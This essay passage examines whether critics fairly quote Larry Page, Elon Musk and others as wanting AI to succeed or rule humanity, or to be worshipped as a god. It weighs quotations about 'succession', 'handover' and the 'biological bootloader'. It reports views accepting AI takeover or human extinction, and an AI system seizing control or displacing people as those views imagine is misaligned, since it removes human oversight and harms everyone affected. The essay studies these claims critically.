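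Alexander's last condition is that the successor should not take over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and seize the Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious and more advanced than humans, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and he doubts that "speciesist" fits any better here. His argument is convincing, but Williams had already set aside such invasions, like the one in *Independence Day*, as fairly easy cases. Williams's benevolent aliens are harder to refuse, and an AI that met all of Alexander's conditions would be much more like them.

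A reader responding to the essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that people should consider making themselves extinct if human life contains more suffering than pleasure, or if humanity does more harm than good to animals and the natural world. The reader also fears that humans will create far more suffering as they expand. Alexander treats a human future as the standard that a successor has to meet, and the reader denies that this is a good standard. The argument doesn't support Page's position, because he wanted life to spread through the galaxy, and digital minds enough like people to satisfy Alexander might spread the suffering too.

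## How critics use the two episodes, and whether the evidence supports them

Critics cite Page's insult mainly as evidence that some founders of AI companies expect AI to replace humanity and accept this, or even want it (the successor claim). They cite Musk's talk of demons and gods as evidence that some founders see the AI they are building as a god (the deity claim).

### What critics take from Page

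Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now attack, has pressed the successor claim hardest. Torres calls the view that digital beings should replace the human species "pro-extinctionism". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes two ways to bring this about, uploading human minds to computers or building separate AIs to take over from people. Torres wrote that building separate AIs had become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, and cited Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier had told Vox that he met many people in AI who thought it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some objected to having babies because a baby might attach them to the biological world. Torres also pointed to "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind", a symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held in a San Francisco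 mansion in June 2025.

In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) attributes to Page the claim that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and adds that on this view people should gracefully hand over to it. Torres links the claim to a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. The essay uses Page to introduce a group of AI figures who are untroubled that AI might push humanity aside. The journalist Garrison Lovely also began his cover story on AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin with Page. Lovely reprints the opening in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete. There he writes that Page has "reportedly argued" that efforts to prevent extinction by AI are "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

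Of these quotations, only "speciesist" is certainly Page's, since several people heard him say it. "Natural and desirable next step" is Tegmark's summary of Page's position. The Wall Street Journal essay quoted the phrase from Tegmark's book, and Torres then presented it as Page's claim. Slashdot's extract also dates the conversation to 2017, when the book came out, instead of 2015.

"Sentimental nonsense" is Isaacson's paraphrase of Page's reaction when Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light. Lovely puts the phrase in quotation marks and applies it to the effort to prevent extinction instead of to Musk's metaphor. But someone could find the metaphor sentimental and still want people to survive.

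The essay changes Page's argument more subtly, to the claim that people should let "the best minds win". That version is closer to the Times account than to Tegmark's book, and it makes Page seem harsher than Tegmark does.

Much of the critics' case still holds after these corrections. Tegmark describes Page as arguing for digital life, not merely forecasting it. That is decent evidence that Page expected digital minds to overtake humans and welcomed the prospect, but not that he wanted humans gone. The critics' version relies heavily on the word "desirable", which is Tegmark's. The conclusion that people should hand over gracefully is Torres's interpretation, and only Musk reports Page saying that extinction would be fine.

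### Sutton and Druggan

Richard Sutton's statements are better evidence for the critics than Page's. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and a former senior scientist at DeepMind, has stated his views publicly, while the account of Page's relies on memories of a party. *Obsolete* reports that Sutton said in July 2023 that AI might push humans out of existence altogether, and that people "should not resist succession". Speaking in 2015, he had imagined that everything had failed and AI had killed everyone, and had asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

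Sutton explained his view to the Wall Street Journal by comparing AIs to children and asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that if people were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". His answer was conditional, but it still accepts human extinction in some circumstances. Only Musk attributes as much to Page. Sutton has won the Turing Award, but he didn't found DeepMind.

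Michael Druggan worked at Musk's company xAI. According to Torres, he argued on X that people should build a superintelligent "worthy successor", and that if it then took the atoms in human bodies to build data centers, they should "accept that fate". Musk fired him soon after learning of the post. Torres writes that Druggan picked up Page's idea, but "worthy successor" was also the title of Faggella's symposium, so his views may have come more from that circle than from Page.

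The episode supports both sides. An employee of a leading AI company held the successor view in an extreme form and was happy to say so in public, but the company's founder would not keep him on.

Nobody has good numbers on how common the view is. Torres calls it "pervasive", while the Wall Street Journal essay calls it "a niche position" with some influential believers. Torres cites Lanier as a witness to its popularity, but Lanier told the essayist that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", though they hold positions of great influence. Lanier's evidence is conversations at dinners, parties and conferences, where people may well say outrageous things for effect. Still, he has heard many of them. The named examples also fit "small but influential" better than "wildly popular".

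### Musk and the bootloader

Critics now use Musk himself as an example. On 3 August 2014, the day after his tweet about nukes, he wrote that he hoped humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, explains that a bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, prepares the system, loads the main software and then stops. In April 2025 Musk repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, this time without "hope" or "unfortunately".

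On 5 October 2026 he went further, posting on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Musk wrote the post during some banter about AI's name. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On 4 October Musk adopted the term and agreed to rename one of his companies SpaceXSI. An admirer then remarked that Musk "was calling it SI in 2014", probably thinking of the old bootloader tweet, and Musk replied with the new post. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (Virtudazo, 2026) presents the new post as a reframing of his earlier warning.

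Others were horrified, and *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Musk had torn off his mask and that his endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that Musk had claimed "we are building a successor species" and had suggested that AI models have "moral patienthood", meaning that their interests count morally. Ball then asked another user whether Musk was right. Torres treats Ball's interpretation as the same as Marcus's, but it is milder, because a successor species could live alongside its predecessor and Ball didn't say that Musk wanted people replaced.

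The post doesn't say whether people survive. Marcus argued that "bootloaders exist to be replaced", but Davis notes that a bootloader isn't necessarily deleted. It hands over control and sits idle. She reads the image more gently than Marcus does, seeing awe in it as well as resignation. She says that people "bootload" for other people all the time, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island did. But those immigrants had human descendants, which is the point in dispute here.

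Marcus also made a more careful claim, that Musk's words were at least "a concession to have us replaced". This is fair as a description of who will be in charge. Musk's tone did change, too. In 2014 he hoped the bootloader theory was wrong, and by 2026 he was describing how a bootloader could consider its existence a success.

Musk has not withdrawn the post, but he came close to clarifying it on 1 December 2026, in *God Coded*. The host, Liel Leibovitz, asked him whether it was a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. According to Huxiu, Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of humans could not compete. But he did not think humans should therefore step aside. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people are resilient, at least on Earth,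 so they should remain as its last backstop. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* gives the same argument in English.

This is an odd defence of humanity, because spare parts are valuable only while the machine might break down. If digital intelligence proved robust, this reason for keeping people would disappear. His other answer was better. He said his favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs protect people and help them to multiply and be happy. He also attacked "extinctionists" who think the Earth would be better with nobody on it, and suggested that they start with themselves.

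Musk expects AI to take humanity's place at the top and has largely accepted that, but he doesn't accept a world without people. Torres's December charge that Musk now seems to share "the very same view" as Druggan is therefore wrong on the point that matters most, because Druggan was willing to accept annihilation. Torres published the charge two days after *God Coded* came out, in an article written earlier.

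Torres stretches another of Musk's predictions in the same article. Musk has said that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth, and Torres adds that the remaining 1% will eventually drop to zero. But Musk was talking about a share, which would fall sharply if digital intelligence grew a thousandfold, even if the human population doubled.

### Two men are not "the founders"

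The views of Page and Musk wouldn't show what the founders of AI companies believe in general, even if critics were right about both men. Torres (2026) responds to this problem in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* by distinguishing people who want separate AIs to displace humanity from people who want to become digital beings themselves. Torres argues that journalists write only about the first group and overlook the second, which is larger. Torres puts Sam Altman in the second group because Altman has said that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

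Neither man says that the human species should die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei probably never would say so publicly. Torres instead argues from a prediction that once digital beings run the world, ordinary humans will be useless to them and will use up resources they want. On this view, anyone who works towards such beings is working towards human extinction. The warning is serious and resembles Musk's and Bostrom's own fears, but a person who rejects the prediction can want digital minds without wanting humans to disappear. Musk has described merging with AI as the best case, in a remark collected by organism.earth, and he presumably didn't think he was describing the end of humanity.

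A newer dispute is about "handover", the idea that people should let a trustworthy AI run the world on their behalf. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei rejected the idea in late November, but argues that Amodei's own writing and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements suggest otherwise. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, makes a criticism that is probably more damaging. He thinks most company leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for after they build superintelligence.

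Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes somebody in that position who works at one of the big AI companies. He told her that he expected a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative, and he feared even more that everyone might die.

His attitude may be much more common among AI's builders than Sutton's. It supports only the weakest form of the successor claim, because he expects AI to take over and has resigned himself to it. Critics can fairly answer that resignation is a poor excuse for someone helping to build AI. But they are wrong to describe his resignation as enthusiasm, or to treat his expectation that AI will rule people as an expectation that it will exterminate them.

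### "Digital god"

The phrase "digital god" seems to go back to Musk's interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023. The Christian Post reported that Page had once told Musk he hoped to build a superintelligence, which Musk "described as a 'digital god'". The religious language is Musk's description of an ambition he remembers Page expressing. The article's headline blurred this by saying that Page "wanted to build AI 'digital god'". In *God Coded*, Leibovitz asked Musk why the idea had disturbed him, and Musk replied that he was worried about safety, not the idea of a digital god.

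Musk is therefore the only witness on this point, and he launched an AI company to compete with Google three months after the Carlson interview. Critics who make the successor claim can cite Tegmark to answer doubts about Musk's motives, but they can't do so here, because Tegmark, Isaacson and the Times reporters don't mention Page talking about a god.

Several writers nonetheless treat the language as a sign of something religious. In a column for The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell (2025) lists Musk's "digital God" alongside Geoffrey Hinton's talk of AI's "godlike" capacities and Ray Kurzweil's prophecy of a singularity, a merging of human and machine intelligence. In *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) introduces the MIT remark by observing that many scientists and executives liken AI to a higher power. The introduction to Torres's 2025 essay is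 about the industry's "push to build digital gods".

Musk's metaphors are poor evidence that he holds religious beliefs about superintelligence. He called it a demon in 2014 and a god in 2023, and a believer would be unlikely to use both words for the same being. Both words imply a power that people can't control, which was his point each time.

O'Connell's list suggests a possible reply, that one such metaphor means little but an industry's habit of using them might mean more. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* argues that computing culture "repeatedly recycles the tropes of traditional religions". Torres finds the same pattern in the beliefs themselves and calls them "digital eschatology", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. In these beliefs, the old world ends, the faithful live forever as software, and paradise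 spreads through the heavens.

The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that people treat AI as a deity. Someone who hopes AI will make them immortal is treating it as a very powerful medicine, which doesn't require worshipping it. The MIT Press Reader gives one example that does fit the deity claim. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, promoted the worship of an AI divinity for a time before returning to mainstream technology. He is a much better example than Musk or Page, but he is only one person.

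Musk has predicted that other people will worship AI. When Leibovitz asked whether people were already making an idol of it, he said that if they weren't yet, they probably would be. He told an old joke in which researchers ask smarter and smarter machines whether God exists, until one answers that now he does. He said that a superintelligence would seem more or less divine, and that "people worship just about anything".

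Nothing in this suggests that Musk intends to join them. *Were humans created in God's image?* (Giatti) reports that he told Leibovitz there was a "good chance" that God had made humans in his image. He then said of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, that "to Optimus, we are the gods", which casts people as the deity and the machine as their creation. Giatti also recalls that in 2024 Musk called himself a "cultural Christian" who was not particularly religious. In another interview that year, he said that his religion was "one of curiosity" and that it was why he wanted more humans in space (Mollman, 2024, *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'*).

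The Catholic news site InfoVaticana makes a more interesting complaint. Its Spanish-language article *Elon Musk* (2026) compares his prediction that people will kneel before superintelligence to the Book of Revelation, in which a power made by human hands demands that everyone on Earth bow down to it. On this view, a demon can also be an object of worship, because idolatry means worshipping the wrong thing. The site accuses Musk of describing an ancient sin as though it were a technical risk, almost a matter of statistics. It doesn't accuse him of worshipping AI, which makes the charge stronger, because he is trying to build superintelligence even though he expects people to kneel before it.
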